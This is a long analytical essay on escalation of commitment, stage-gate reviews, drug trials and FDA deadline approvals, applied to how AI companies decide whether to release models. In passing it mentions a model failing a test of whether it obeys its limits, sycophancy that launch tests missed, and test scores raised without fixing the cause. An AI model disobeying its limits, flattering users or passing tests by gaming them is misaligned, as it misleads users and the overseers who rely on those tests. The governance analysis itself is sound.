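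The researchers showed the financial figures to 20 academic experts, and all 20 chose to stop. Among the executives, 34 percent of a control group (14 of 41) continued, compared with between 45 and 100 percent in the other conditions.

The researchers then compared five decision aids. Giving the executives better information made little difference, and neither did having them write their own stopping rule at launch. Bringing in a new decision maker when it was time to decide worked best, followed closely by a stopping rule set for the executives beforehand. If the lowest continuation rate, 45 percent, belongs to the new decision makers, as the ranking implies, then even the best aid left continuation 11 percentage points above the control group.

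For anyone designing a release gate, the most useful comparison is between rules that decision-makers set for themselves and rules that someone else sets for them. Both kinds were written before the bad news arrived, so setting a criterion early is not enough to make it work. An executive who is optimistic about a launch may set an easy target, and may also feel entitled to reinterpret their own rule. Both are harder to do when someone else sets the rule.

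None of these remedies is likely to prevent every mistake. A third of the managers in the control group continued when every expert stopped, so some of the mistakes probably had nothing to do with commitment. People also misread figures or trust their own hunches over an analyst's forecast.

### Favourable beliefs and new decision makers

A new decision maker might do better because they have no past decision to defend, or because they never came to believe in the product. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) describes an experiment designed to separate these two explanations, in which MBA students and middle managers were given the truck valve case.

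In the high-involvement group, participants decided whether to launch the product and heard that a success would probably put them on the fast track to senior management. Those who launched it became its brand manager. In the low-involvement group, a domineering boss made the decision, and participants only gave the boss their anonymous opinion of the product's prospects. They then spent two years on an unrelated project before returning to help with the reassessment. They had no public decision to defend, but most had formed a favourable view of the product.

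Of the 130 participants in the final analysis, 68 (52 percent) chose to continue. The more involved participants were more likely to continue, as in many earlier experiments. But once the analysis accounted for what each person believed about the product after the bad news, involvement no longer had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.12). The main cause of escalation was that people's earlier optimism distorted how they read the new evidence.

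The researchers described the distortion with a simple equation. Leaving out their notation, it is:

updated belief about one factor = a × new evidence + b × earlier belief about that factor + c × earlier overall optimism

The weights a and b depend on how reliable the new evidence and the earlier belief are. The weight c should be zero, because general enthusiasm for a product is not evidence about its market share. Suppose a manager had rated the product's likely market share at 7 out of 10, the new figures justify a 3, and both are equally reliable. The new rating should be 5. If the manager's overall optimism was 8 and c is 0.1, the rating is 5.8 instead, which could be enough for the manager to keep the product.

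A release review could go wrong in the same way. When a model does badly on a test of whether it obeys its limits, reviewers should combine that result with what they already knew about its obedience and disregard their impression that it is an excellent model. The researchers also suspected that people consider a factor less important after receiving bad news about it. A company that did this with safety tests might sincerely conclude that the test its model failed was never very informative.

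This may explain why better information helped the executives so little. In three experiments, Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2011) tested whether people avoid unwelcome facts after a bad decision, and found no bias in how they searched for information. If people find the right evidence but give it too little weight, a longer report will not help much.

In *Preference-based escalation*, Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009) similarly found in two experiments that people who had chosen a project tended to like it more, and that this preference fully explained why they kept investing. Participants who had not chosen the project but preferred it invested about as much and persisted about as long.

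Replacing the decision maker therefore helps little if the replacement already supports the project. An independent gatekeeper is a decision maker at a gate who neither started the project nor gains from its launch. These experiments suggest a further requirement, that the gatekeeper not already be convinced of the project's merits. This is hard to arrange inside an AI company. By the time OpenAI considers a public release, employees have usually worked with the model, and those who find it useful will have formed a favourable opinion of it before they see the final safety results.

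People may be especially likely to continue failing projects when they are developing new products. In *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process* (Schmidt, 1996), 285 business people reviewed a failing project three times. They were more committed to it when they had started it themselves or when the product was highly innovative, although everyone received the same poor forecasts. Commitment generally fell from one review to the next, which is a reason to hold several reviews. But the effects of having started the project and of the product's innovativeness did not fade, so repeating a review is not a substitute for having someone else conduct it.

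### Stopping rules and near misses

Simonson and Staw compared six ways of reducing commitment in *Deescalation strategies* (1992). One was to set a minimum target in advance, with the understanding that the company would change course if it missed. Later researchers have often recommended such targets, and the result for fixed rules in the executive experiment supports using them, but Liang found a situation in which they backfire.

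In one experiment, 128 MBA students read a case about truck valves, and some were told that the product had to win at least 25 percent of the market. Its share was 25.25 percent after one year and 23.75 percent after two, so a strict reading of the rule required ending the product. Yet students who knew the rule were more likely to continue the product than students who did not.

Liang's explanation is that the rule gave people an easier goal. In this account, they compared 23.75 with 25 and saw a product that had nearly made it, whereas people without a rule compared its performance with the company's original ambitions and saw a failure. The ratings fit this explanation. Among students who had not launched the product, those with a rule rated its performance as less bad (4.64 against 5.44 on a nine-point scale) and its objectives as more attainable (5.57 against 4.53). The rule also undermined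 the other main remedy, bringing in new decision makers. They were more likely than the original ones to stop when there was no rule, but a near miss under a rule made them more inclined to continue too.

Liang tested only a narrow miss, so the experiment doesn't show that stopping rules are generally harmful. His rule was also just a number that students could ignore. If the company had withdrawn the product automatically at 24.9 percent, nobody's feelings about the remaining gap would have mattered. When a review has to leave room for judgement, its designers can still decide in advance what happens after a near miss. For example, they might allow one retest and name the person who will judge it. Similarly, OpenAI has a rule for uncertain cases, under which staff should pause work if they can't dismiss an alarm within 30 minutes.

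GPT-6.1 Astra is an exception to Liang's result. OpenAI's head of safety systems described it as a near miss, but the company still cancelled the release, perhaps because customers already had its predecessor.

### Accountability, reputation and advice

Simonson and Staw also proposed judging people by how they reach a decision instead of by how it turns out. An executive who expects blame for a failed project has a reason to keep it going, and expecting credit for careful reasoning would make it easier to stop. Their experiment supported the proposal, and writers on management have repeated the advice.

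The finding that people are less likely to continue a failing project when they are judged by their reasoning rather than by results has not held up well. *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment* (Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues, 2021) followed the original materials and procedure as closely as possible and did not find the effects. A second experiment used a stronger form of accountability, and the replication failed overall. Judging people by their reasoning may still be good management in other ways, but a company shouldn't rely on it to make executives abandon failing projects.

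Making failure less painful has not worked well either. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions for the Management* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, 1989) tested the idea on 123 employees with managerial experience at an international engineering firm. In the scenario, which the firm's management helped write, an employee has spent $60,000 of a $100,000 budget trying to win a customer who now seems likely to buy from a competitor. Spending the remaining $40,000 offers a 20 percent chance of recovering the full $100,000, so the expected return is $20,000, half of the additional spending.

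Some employees read that the earlier spending had shown good judgement, and others that it had shown poor judgement. Reading that it had shown good judgement did not make employees more willing to stop. The researchers also told half of the participants that a predecessor had authorised the spending, and found conditional support for having different people make the first and later decisions. The participants were experienced and were making a familiar kind of decision in their own company's language, so the result is somewhat more relevant to real firms than results from students.

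Executives may also have good reason to worry that stopping will hurt their reputation. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) ran three experiments with 3,888 people and found that people trust decision makers more when they persist with a failing course of action. People seem to take persistence as a sign that someone keeps their commitments. An executive who withdraws a product after promising it to customers and staff could therefore lose some of their trust, even if withdrawing it is right.

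There is better evidence that outside advice helps people stop failing projects. In *What Keeps Managers Away from a Losing Course of Action?*, Behrens and Ernst (2014) studied 137 research and development managers deciding whether to keep funding an innovation project in a stage-gate process, which divides product development into stages with a go/no-go decision between each. Visual decision aids and advice from a consultant both made the managers less likely to continue, and combining them had the largest effect. The combination was more effective before the product went on sale than afterwards.

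This seems to conflict with two other results. Better information hardly helped Boulding's executives, and Schmidt found that the credibility of the source of information about a project made no difference. The most likely explanation is that a consultant offers a recommendation as well as facts. A manager can quietly discount a disappointing number, but has to consciously disagree with someone who says the project should end. If so, a safety report should include a clear recommendation along with its test results. OpenAI's advisory group does make recommendations, though the company has not committed to publishing them.

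### When the original decision maker does better

Twenty years after testing the five decision aids, two of the same researchers found an exception to their best remedy. *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?* (Boulding, Guha and Staelin, 2017) presented the initial investment as a "real option", in which a company pays for the chance to invest more later without having to. For instance, it might build a small trial factory and plan to build a large one only if the trial goes well.

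In several studies, people who had assessed the project in this form reacted more strongly to later bad news about the key event. They considered the news more negative and more important, and they escalated their commitment less. In these cases, keeping the original decision maker led to better decisions than bringing in a new one, contrary to the usual advice.

This makes sense if people continue failing projects because of their beliefs about them. Someone who approves a project as a sound investment expects it to succeed and interprets later evidence accordingly. Approving it as an option instead requires thinking from the start about what would make it not worth continuing. A person who has done that will recognise such an event when it happens, while a newcomer may see only one disappointing figure among many.

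An AI developer could use the same approach when it begins a training run. Executives could approve the training and list the findings that would rule out an October release, rather than approve the release itself at the start. This would take very little effort. However, over the months of work they might again come to expect an October release, especially once someone has announced a date, and the option format is of little use if nobody seriously considers stopping.

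The conflict with the 1997 results is smaller than it looks. In an ordinary launch, the original decision maker knows the product but is biased in favour of it, so a newcomer is the safer choice. Presenting the launch as an option can remove that bias without losing the knowledge. A company that can't tell whether its executives see a launch as optional should probably still bring in someone else to decide.

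### Bad loans in real banks

Participants in laboratory experiments lose nothing when an imaginary company fails. Banks provide a more realistic test because an executive who approved a loan must later decide whether to admit that the borrower won't repay it. *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years. When senior managers left, their banks tended to set aside more money for loan losses and write off more bad loans. The study found no sign that large write-offs led managers to leave.

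So the pattern that Staw proposed in 1976, and that others have struggled to reproduce in the laboratory, does appear in banks' accounts. But new managers also have an incentive to write off loans, because they can blame their predecessors for the losses and their own results will look better afterwards. Some of the loans might have recovered with patience. A new decision maker at a release gate could have a similar incentive to hold back a predecessor's model, which would lead to more false stops, although this seems a minor danger while most of the pressure favours release.

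A rule that brings in a new decision maker could also backfire. Suppose a bank transfers a loan to a different officer, or monitors it more closely, whenever the borrower's risk rating worsens. If the officer who approved the loan also assigns the rating, that officer has a reason not to lower it, to avoid closer supervision or losing the account. The rule might then work well on the loans it reaches but miss others that officers should have downgraded.

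AI developers face the same risk, because nearly all their rules depend on a classification. If the team that wants to launch a model also rates its capabilities, it has a motive to rate the model just below the threshold, and the motive grows as the review required above the threshold becomes more demanding. A developer can reduce the problem by having someone outside the team assign the rating, or by reviewing a random sample of the models that the team rated as safe.

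### From failing products to dangerous models

Most of these experiments set no deadline. The students in Staw's and Armstrong's experiments could take as long as they liked, and the valve case did not require a decision by a particular date. That case mentions a competitor, but only as one of several influences on future profits. The results therefore show how people treat bad news about their own projects, but provide almost no evidence about how they treat it in a hurry. One guess is that haste makes matters worse by leaving less time to reconsider a first impression.

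The participants also had clearer evidence and fewer choices than a release committee. They knew the product's market share, and they could only continue or withdraw. Test results for an AI model are often ambiguous, as when OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and optimism can sway a decision more easily when the evidence is ambiguous. But a committee that can delay or restrict a model should find it easier to act on bad news than an executive who had to abandon a product.

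The experiments suggest that a frontier safety framework will restrain project teams better than it restrains the company's leaders. The team building a model works under thresholds set by others, and stopping rules of that kind worked in the experiments. The chief executive approves both the thresholds and the launches, so for that person the thresholds are closer to the self-written rules that hardly helped. Anthropic's promise to pause was self-written in this sense, and the company withdrew it before having to keep it.

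The biggest difference between the valve company's decision and an AI release is financial. The valve company lost money by continuing, so an executive who overcame the bias would have served its shareholders, but an AI company may profit from releasing a dangerous model. New decision makers and fixed rules correct errors of judgement. A new decision maker can also help with a conflict of interest, but only if that person doesn't share the company's interest in the launch, and a fixed rule can help only if the company can't change it.

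Experiments on conflicts of interest are more relevant here than those on failing products. Armstrong's *Social Irresponsibility in Management* describes a role-playing exercise in which groups act as the board of a company that sells a harmful drug, Panalba. Of the people who answered a questionnaire, 97 percent called one of the available decisions irresponsible. To change how participants understood their role, Armstrong told some that directors should represent everyone with an interest in the company, and placed others on boards where the different interest groups had representatives. Both kinds of board also received information about how each decision would affect shareholders, employees and customers. Under these conditions, the share choosing that decision fell to 22 percent of 116 groups.

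Armstrong changed the directors' role and their information together, so the result can't show which mattered more. The participants also had no shares to lose. But the exercise concerns the choice AI executives face between their company's profits and other people's safety, and it tested a remedy, which was to change whom the decision makers answer to. Even then, more than a fifth of the boards chose the option that almost everyone outside the exercise considered irresponsible.

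## Field studies of product-development gates

Many companies outside AI use stage-gate processes, which give managers several chances to stop a bad project. Researchers who studied real companies found that weak projects often got through, even though the gates should prevent some of the mistakes people made in those experiments.

### Small bets and repeated decisions

A project begins with a little work, such as a rough design and a sales estimate. Senior managers then meet at a gate, compare the results with the criteria for that stage, and either pay for the next stage or end the project. Later stages usually cost more, so the company spends most of its money only after it has learned a good deal. According to *The Stage-Gate® Product Innovation System*, an encyclopedia chapter on the method, the managers at each gate control the resources the next stage needs. They can therefore stop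 a project by withholding staff and money.

The same chapter estimates that only one in nine new-product concepts becomes a commercial success, so it matters that companies reject ideas early, before spending much on them. Suppose a company has nine ideas, and the three stages cost $100,000, $1 million and $10 million per idea. If managers approve every idea at every gate, the company spends about $100 million. If they reject six ideas at the first gate and two more at the second, it spends $13.9 million.

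A review just before an AI release comes too late to save money in this way. OpenAI's newer reviews between research, internal use and public release are closer to a stage-gate process.

Ordinary product gates also serve a different purpose from a safety review. *The Stage-Gate Approach to Developing New Offerings*, a textbook chapter, describes their ultimate goal as market success with as little risk and waste as possible. A dangerous AI model might pass every commercial test. Studies of these gates can show why a company fails to stop a project that is unlikely to make money, but not how well anyone judges whether a product is dangerous.

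### Why Sony Ericsson's gates stopped so little

The most useful case for understanding release reviews is Sony Ericsson, a former mobile phone maker. Klingebiel and Esser (2020), in *Stage-Gate Escalation*, studied how the company allocated resources to innovation projects. Each project had a business case, an argument that the product would earn more than it cost. The gates were supposed to keep early commitments small and remove projects whose business case no longer held up. The researchers found a different obstacle to stopping a project at each point in its life.

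At the early gates, too much was uncertain for anyone to disprove a business case. If a team predicts that a phone will sell two million units two years from now, a sceptic can call the number optimistic but can't show it is wrong. A manager who needs a definite reason to refuse will probably let the project continue, especially since the next stage is cheap.

Better information that a sceptic could have used became available later, but by then people were increasingly focused on finishing the product, which discouraged them from updating the business case. A project could therefore reach a late gate with a forecast made when nobody knew much.

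Some teams did revise their business cases downwards, but the revisions drew more attention from the organisation, and that attention appeared to make stopping the project less likely. A plausible explanation is that once senior people know a project is in trouble, they can offer it more engineers, a new design or another customer, and ending the project before trying these may seem premature.

Together, the findings explain how a company can hold many reviews without having a good opportunity to stop a project. Another gate would not have helped much, because it would have had the same problem as the others.

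The second finding also adds to the laboratory evidence. In the escalation experiments, researchers gave participants the bad news, and participants only had to respond to it. Sony Ericsson had to redo its forecasts to find the bad news, and a team busy finishing a product may never do that.

Klingebiel and Esser replicated all three findings with data from a second company, so the findings were probably not specific to one phone maker. The third is still the least certain, because managers may have paid the most attention to their most important projects and also had good reasons to be patient with them. In that case, the attention itself did not cause them to continue the projects. Researchers could separate these explanations with an experiment, but usually not from records of past decisions.

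AI developers could run into all three problems. Before training, nobody can show that a planned model will be dangerous. Later, when everyone is preparing the launch, a team might rely on tests of an earlier version, as some of the Financial Times's sources said OpenAI had done. If a late test goes badly, the company may assign its best engineers to fix the result, and they might improve the score without removing the cause, a risk Fazl Barez saw for GPT-6.1 Astra.

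Each problem needs a different remedy. At an early gate, where managers can't yet judge the forecast itself, they could approve the project as an option, as some participants in the experiments did. At later gates, they could refuse to consider a report until someone outside the team has updated it. And before any bad result arrives, they could set a time limit for rescuing the project.

### Borrowing time from later stages

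Managers can also miss the right moment to stop because they can't tell from their schedule how late the project is. *The Boiled Frog Syndrome in Project Management* (Van Oorschot, 2014) describes TechCar, a semiconductor company's project to develop a chip for car entertainment systems. An experienced team missed every milestone, and the company cancelled the project after spending 85 weeks and €20 million on it.

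The underlying problem was a small but persistent shortage of staff. Hiring and training people takes time, so the managers repeatedly extended the current stage instead and planned to complete the later ones faster. The official schedule still appeared to have spare time, and the team discovered only in week 53 that none was left. It then had to renegotiate with the customer.

In a simple example, a team plans four stages of 20 weeks each, with testing last. Each of the first three stages takes four weeks longer than planned, and each time the team takes those weeks from testing. At every review, the schedule still shows the project finishing in week 80. No single four-week cut would seem very serious, but together they reduce testing from 20 weeks to eight.

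TechCar's managers also received mixed news, with most meetings covering some progress and some setbacks. The team usually concluded that the project was late but not in serious trouble. *Anatomy of a decision trap in complex new product development projects* (2013), the academic paper on the case, attributes the team's blurred view of the project to several "information filters". Because each meeting dealt with what had changed since the last one, small losses could accumulate without anyone discussing the total.

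TechCar is a single project, and the researchers chose it because it failed. Other teams may take time from later stages and still finish successfully, so the case can't show how risky the practice is. But the mechanism is easy to recognise in AI development, where GPT-4o's testers faced the same time pressure.

Van Oorschot recommends that managers look at how the effects of events accumulate. For a release gate, this could mean recording the testing time in the original plan and reporting at every meeting how much of it is left. Keeping this record would take almost no effort. It would show executives that they were shortening the safety review, even if they thought they were only adjusting a schedule, but it would not make them restore the time.

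### Drug companies with few alternatives

A company may also continue a weak project because it has no alternative. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, compared small drug companies that had no product on the market with established ones that had many. They followed 235 cancer drugs that entered human trials between 1990 and 2002.

Drug trials are a natural series of gates. Phase I is a small trial that mainly tests safety, Phase II also tests whether the drug works, and Phase III may involve thousands of patients. After each phase, the company decides whether to pay for the next. The small companies studied were much more willing than the larger ones to enter Phase II, but their drugs did worse afterwards.

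| Outcome | Small companies | Established companies |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs that entered Phase II within two years | 61.4% (59 of 96) | 45.3% (63 of 139) |
| Average share of Phase II patients whose tumours shrank | 6.1% | 12.0% |
| Of the drugs in the first row, share that reached Phase III within three years | 13.6% (8 of 59) | 34.9% (22 of 63) |
| Of the drugs in the first row, share that US regulators approved | 8.5% | 28.6% |

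The researchers explain the difference with a simple model. Let p be the chance that Phase II succeeds, X the value of a success, I the cost of the trial, and A what the company could get for the drug if it stopped. Shareholders do best if the company continues only when

pX − I ≥ A.

The manager of a small company also receives a private benefit, b, from continuing, such as keeping a job that depends on this one drug. The manager therefore continues when

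pX − I + b ≥ A.

Suppose a success is worth $500 million, the trial costs $23.5 million and the company could sell the drug now for $1.5 million. Shareholders would want at least a 5 percent chance of success before continuing. If continuing is worth an extra $10 million to the manager, a 3 percent chance is enough for the manager. A drug with a 4 percent chance would then go ahead, although continuing would leave shareholders $5 million worse off on average than selling it.

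Managers at established companies also enjoy running projects, but the people who decide which drugs advance are more senior and choose among many candidates, so they have less reason to favour any one drug. They are close to independent gatekeepers, although they gain from the company's success as a whole.

There was little evidence that small companies accepted worse odds in pursuit of larger payoffs from more original drugs or bigger markets. The two groups' drugs were about equally novel, and controlling for novelty and market size hardly changed the result. The few drugs that small companies brought to market also sold less, averaging $108.4 million in their third year compared with $204.3 million for those of established companies.

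Self-interest is still an incomplete explanation. If both groups had started with equally good drugs and developed them equally well, the small companies, which were less selective, should have had at least as many approvals per drug. Instead, regulators approved 6 percent of all the small companies' drugs and 15 percent of the others'. The small companies probably had weaker drugs, less skill in running trials, or both, so the gap in the table partly reflects a difference in ability as well as in willingness to stop. This doesn't justify their decisions, because a company with weaker drugs should advance fewer of them.

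The pattern was stronger among small companies with large cash reserves, which took 75.6 percent of their drugs into Phase II. Only one of those 31 drugs went on to Phase III. Small companies with little cash behaved more like established companies, presumably because they had to persuade outside investors to pay for the next trial. A shortage of cash could instead make AI companies more eager to proceed, because they start earning money when they release a model, whereas a drug company spends money when it enters Phase II.

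Guedj and Scharfstein point out that the private benefit in the model can also represent a manager's excessive optimism. Their data can't distinguish a manager who knowingly protects a job from one who sincerely believes in a poor drug. The remedy is partly the same for both, since someone choosing among several projects is less likely to do either. An AI developer could give its release decisions to a person responsible for all its models and keep an acceptable alternative ready, which OpenAI had when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

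A contract can make a large company less selective. In *The effects of integration and organization on investment decisions and performance* (2005), Guedj studied 4,057 drug projects at 40 large companies, including 447 projects done under contract with a smaller firm that had discovered the drug. The large companies continued the contract projects more often than their own, but the contract projects were less likely to succeed. Guedj suspected that the contracts were too rigid to let the companies respond to changed circumstances. An AI developer that promises a partner a model by a certain date may similarly weaken its own review, so it would do well to make the promise conditional on the model passing that review.

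### What companies that stop projects do differently

Some companies do end projects regularly. *Optionality and Selectiveness in Innovation* (Klingebiel and Rammer, 2021) used a large European survey to compare companies that had abandoned projects during development with those that had not. The first group ran more projects and more varied ones, which probably helped them see other uses for the money. These companies also tended to commit resources in steps, employ dedicated portfolio managers, and reward people for ending projects efficiently.

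The survey can't show that these practices caused the companies to stop more projects. A company with many projects needs a portfolio manager anyway, and will abandon more projects because it has more to abandon. But the pattern is consistent with the evidence from drug companies, where the same people also chose among several candidates.

The drug company AstraZeneca is a rare documented example of a business that changed its criteria and measured the result. It had been bringing more drugs into late trials than its competitors, but a larger share of them failed, according to BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018). The company's goals for the number of projects seem to have been part of the problem. *In Vitro Cancer Models*, a review of cancer research methods, reports that such goals appeared to harm decisions by distracting from the need to understand the biology.

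In 2011 AstraZeneca told its teams to concentrate on whether they had the right biological target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. It also tried to build a culture in which people looked for the truth about a drug instead of merely moving it forward. The share of drug candidates that successfully completed Phase III rose from 4 percent in 2005–2010 to 19 percent in 2012–2016.

It is hard to know how much of this improvement came from better decisions about stopping projects. *Six decades of evidence*, a paper on why drugs fail, points out that AstraZeneca also changed how it chose targets, selected patients and assessed safety. Other companies were improving at the same time. *The endless frontier?*, a study of more than 50,000 drug projects between 1990 and 2017, found that failure rates had recently fallen in every phase of clinical research and that companies had become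 quicker to identify projects they should stop.

A success rate can also rise because a company takes fewer risks. A company that tests 100 candidates with a 4 percent success rate gets four drugs, and so does one that tests 21 candidates with a 19 percent rate. The second company wastes far less money, but its success rate doesn't show whether it also rejected some good drugs at the start. BioCentury noted that the results covered well-established targets, and that new areas of biology would be a better test.

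The case against counting projects is stronger than the case for these particular criteria. An AI developer that rewards its teams for the number of models they launch, or for launching on time, gives them a reason to treat the safety review as an obstacle. It could instead reward them for finding a serious fault early, much as the companies in the European survey rewarded abandoning projects efficiently.

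Drug companies stop some projects for safety reasons. *Six decades of evidence* reports that safety problems accounted for more than half of the project closures in AstraZeneca's original analysis. Pfizer had spent $800 million on torcetrapib, a heart drug that it expected to become one of the best-selling medicines ever, but it quickly stopped development when it learned that the drug increased the risk of death. Pfizer's commercial interest also favoured stopping, because a heart drug that increases deaths has little hope of approval.

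### The cost of strict gates

The evidence so far favours firmer gates, but strict criteria can also damage a project. *Stage-Gate Controls, Learning Failure, and Adverse Effect on Novel New Products* (Sethi and Iqbal, 2008) surveyed 120 projects that used a stage-gate process. Projects whose managers repeatedly applied strict, objective criteria were less flexible, and inflexible teams more often failed to learn what they needed to. The problem was worse where technology was changing quickly. When the product was novel, this failure to learn also hurt its sales.

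This may happen because a team that must meet a particular target at the next gate has little reason to investigate anything else, even if it discovers that the target no longer makes sense. The target is probably about right for a familiar product, but managers choose the target for a new kind of product when they know least about it.

Sethi and Iqbal also examined a common compromise, in which managers relax the evaluation and let a project through a gate conditionally, and found that it did not reduce the harm. This is a reason, besides the danger to users in the meantime, to be sceptical of releasing an AI model on condition that the team finishes its tests later.

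A survey of this kind can't fully establish cause and effect, because managers may apply stricter criteria to projects that already worry them, and those projects would probably do worse anyway. Defenders of the method also deny that it has to be rigid, and *Perspective*, an article on the method's use and future, calls that idea a misconception. Cooper and Zhao (2026), in *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, go further and argue that AI has shortened development so much that companies should now try to learn as fast as possible rather than make perfect investment decisions. That may be good advice when a company can correct a product's mistakes after launch, but it is much riskier when a mistake could help someone make a weapon.

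Small early commitments can also lead managers to stop the wrong projects. *Get fat fast* examines projects whose workload people usually underestimate at the start. Giving such a project only a few staff may cause delays that later persuade managers to end it, even though it could have succeeded with more people. Similarly, if an AI developer assigns three people to a new kind of safety test and the work falls behind, executives may conclude that the test is impractical when it only needed more staff.

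Wrongly stopping a project can also affect later decisions. In experiments reported in *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026), some innovation managers became more likely to persist with a failing project after mistakenly abandoning a promising one. A reviewer who wrongly blocks one AI model could therefore find it harder to block the next, even when the evidence for blocking it is stronger. In *Motivating Innovation*, another laboratory study, the threat of cancellation discouraged less confident employees from innovating but attracted more confident ones.

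The survey's most important warning for AI developers is about criteria they write before a new kind of model exists. These criteria can be too strict, but they can also miss a danger entirely, as OpenAI's launch tests missed sycophancy.

A developer could address this by specifying the harm it wants to prevent and letting reviewers change the tests as they learn more. For example, the lasting criterion might be that a model must not substantially help an untrained person make a biological weapon, while the questions used to measure this could change with every model. Making the criteria vaguer would be a worse solution, because executives could reinterpret them even more easily than the self-written rules that hardly helped in the experiments.

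The developer would still need to control when the tests change. Reviewers could add a test at any time, including after seeing something worrying, but the launching team could not remove one after seeing the score. If a test is no longer useful, someone outside the team could retire it before the next model is ready. Some late tests would raise false alarms and stop launches unnecessarily. But reviewers could learn about a new model without giving the launching team an easy way to lower the standard.

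## Drug approvals made just before a deadline

In the United States, after a drug passes its maker's own gates, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reads the trial results and decides whether the company may sell it. The FDA's reviewers did not develop the drug and earn nothing from its sales, so they are much more independent than an AI developer's own safety staff. But they have worked to deadlines since 1992, and researchers have compared the drugs they approved just before a deadline with those they approved at other times.

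### The review clock

For two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug, and critics complained more about its slowness than its refusals. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies would pay fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, in exchange for faster decisions. By 2008, the fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA expected to spend on new drug reviews that year, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

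The FDA originally had 12 months from the date a company submitted its application to review a standard drug, and six months for a priority drug, meaning one that significantly improves on existing treatments or has no satisfactory alternative. In 1997 the standard limit fell to 10 months. The FDA aims to meet the limit for nine drugs in ten. For novel drugs it now has two extra months at the start, and it may take another three if the company makes a major amendment to its application, according to Citeline's *User Fee Goal Dates*.

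If the FDA missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars for staff. But once a review was late, it could no longer count towards the target, so reviewers had much less reason to hurry. Reviewers could also meet a deadline by rejecting the drug, because the FDA had only promised a decision.

### Approvals in the deadline month

If deadlines influence reviewers, approvals should cluster just before them. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, tested this with 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated the rate at which the FDA approved drugs still awaiting a decision. For priority drugs with a six-month deadline, they reported that this rate was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and that it fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth.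 Before the Act, the rate was lower in the sixth month than in the fourth or the eighth.

For standard drugs, the surge in approvals moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when the deadline changed. That shift is hard to explain without the deadline, although the drop in approvals after the tenth month was not statistically significant.

Carpenter and his colleagues then looked at what happened to 337 drugs after approval. They compared drugs approved in the deadline month or the month before it with all the others. The outcomes included new black-box warnings (the most prominent safety warnings on a drug's label) and withdrawals from the market for safety reasons.

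Compared with other drugs, those approved just before a deadline had an odds ratio of 3.27 for a new black-box warning and 6.92 for a safety withdrawal. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. If 5 percent of the other drugs later receive a warning, their odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 3.27 gives odds of 0.172 for the drugs approved just before a deadline, which is a chance of about 15 percent.

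Both estimates are very imprecise because these events are rare. The standard errors imply 95 percent confidence intervals of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. Safety alerts were also more common among drugs approved just before a deadline, but the increase in discontinued dosage forms was not statistically significant.

An alternative explanation is that reviewers approve the easy drugs early and use all the available time on the difficult ones, which would cause more trouble later however careful the review. Carpenter and his colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience. They also compared the drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs the FDA approved at a similar point in the review before 1992, when no deadline was near, and got similar results. These checks make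 the alternative less likely, but a reviewer may know that a drug is difficult for reasons these variables don't measure.

### What reviewers may have cut short

At the end of a review, the FDA settles the label's instructions for doctors, including doses, warnings and which patients shouldn't take the drug. It may also consult a committee of outside experts. Carpenter and his colleagues suggested that deadlines leave less time for this late work on labelling and risk management.

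They did not test this directly, but they had some evidence for it. In a 2003 survey by the government inspectors who oversee the FDA, staff worried about having too little time at the end of a review, and the inspectors described a "rush to finalize drug labels". Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were also less likely than earlier drugs to go before an expert committee. Committee reviews seemed even rarer among drugs approved close to a deadline, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two analyses.

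If this explanation is right, many of the affected drugs deserved approval but were approved with the wrong conditions. An AI developer faces a similar danger if it decides late in a review who may use a model and which requests the model should refuse. The developer could run every planned test on time and still have only a day or two to work out what the results mean for those restrictions.

### The dispute over the data

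Carpenter had first reported the safety problem in March 2008, in a New England Journal of Medicine paper with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn. They found that 14 percent of drugs approved near a deadline later received a black-box warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3 percent of other drugs. The FDA then found errors in their data. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five warnings but replied that the agency's records had "missed a whole bunch". He published his raw data and a 151-page memo. His corrected figures were 15 and 5 percent.

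The FDA also released its own data, with lists of the drugs concerned. The two sides agreed that there were 88 deadline approvals and 226 others, but disagreed about what happened to the drugs afterwards. The last row of the table counts every drug on either of the FDA's lists.

| Source and outcome | Approved near a deadline | Approved at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Original 2008 paper, warning or withdrawal | 14% | 3% |
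| Carpenter's correction, warning or withdrawal | 15% | 5% |
| FDA, withdrawal | 5.7% | 2.7% |
| FDA, new black-box warning | 11.4% | 8.4% |
| FDA, warning or withdrawal | 14.8% | 10.2% |

Carpenter and the FDA almost agree about the deadline drugs, but the FDA counted roughly twice as many drugs with safety problems in the comparison group as Carpenter did. Deadline drugs still did worse in the FDA's figures, but neither difference the agency tested was statistically significant (p = 0.19 for withdrawals and 0.395 for warnings). Five deadline drugs and six others were withdrawn, so reclassifying one or two drugs could noticeably change the withdrawal result.

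In *Time Enough for Safety*, FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli also challenged the 2012 paper. They argued that it contained clear data errors and omitted obvious factors that could affect both when a drug is approved and how safe it proves. After correcting the data and adding such factors, they found that the link between time constraints and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

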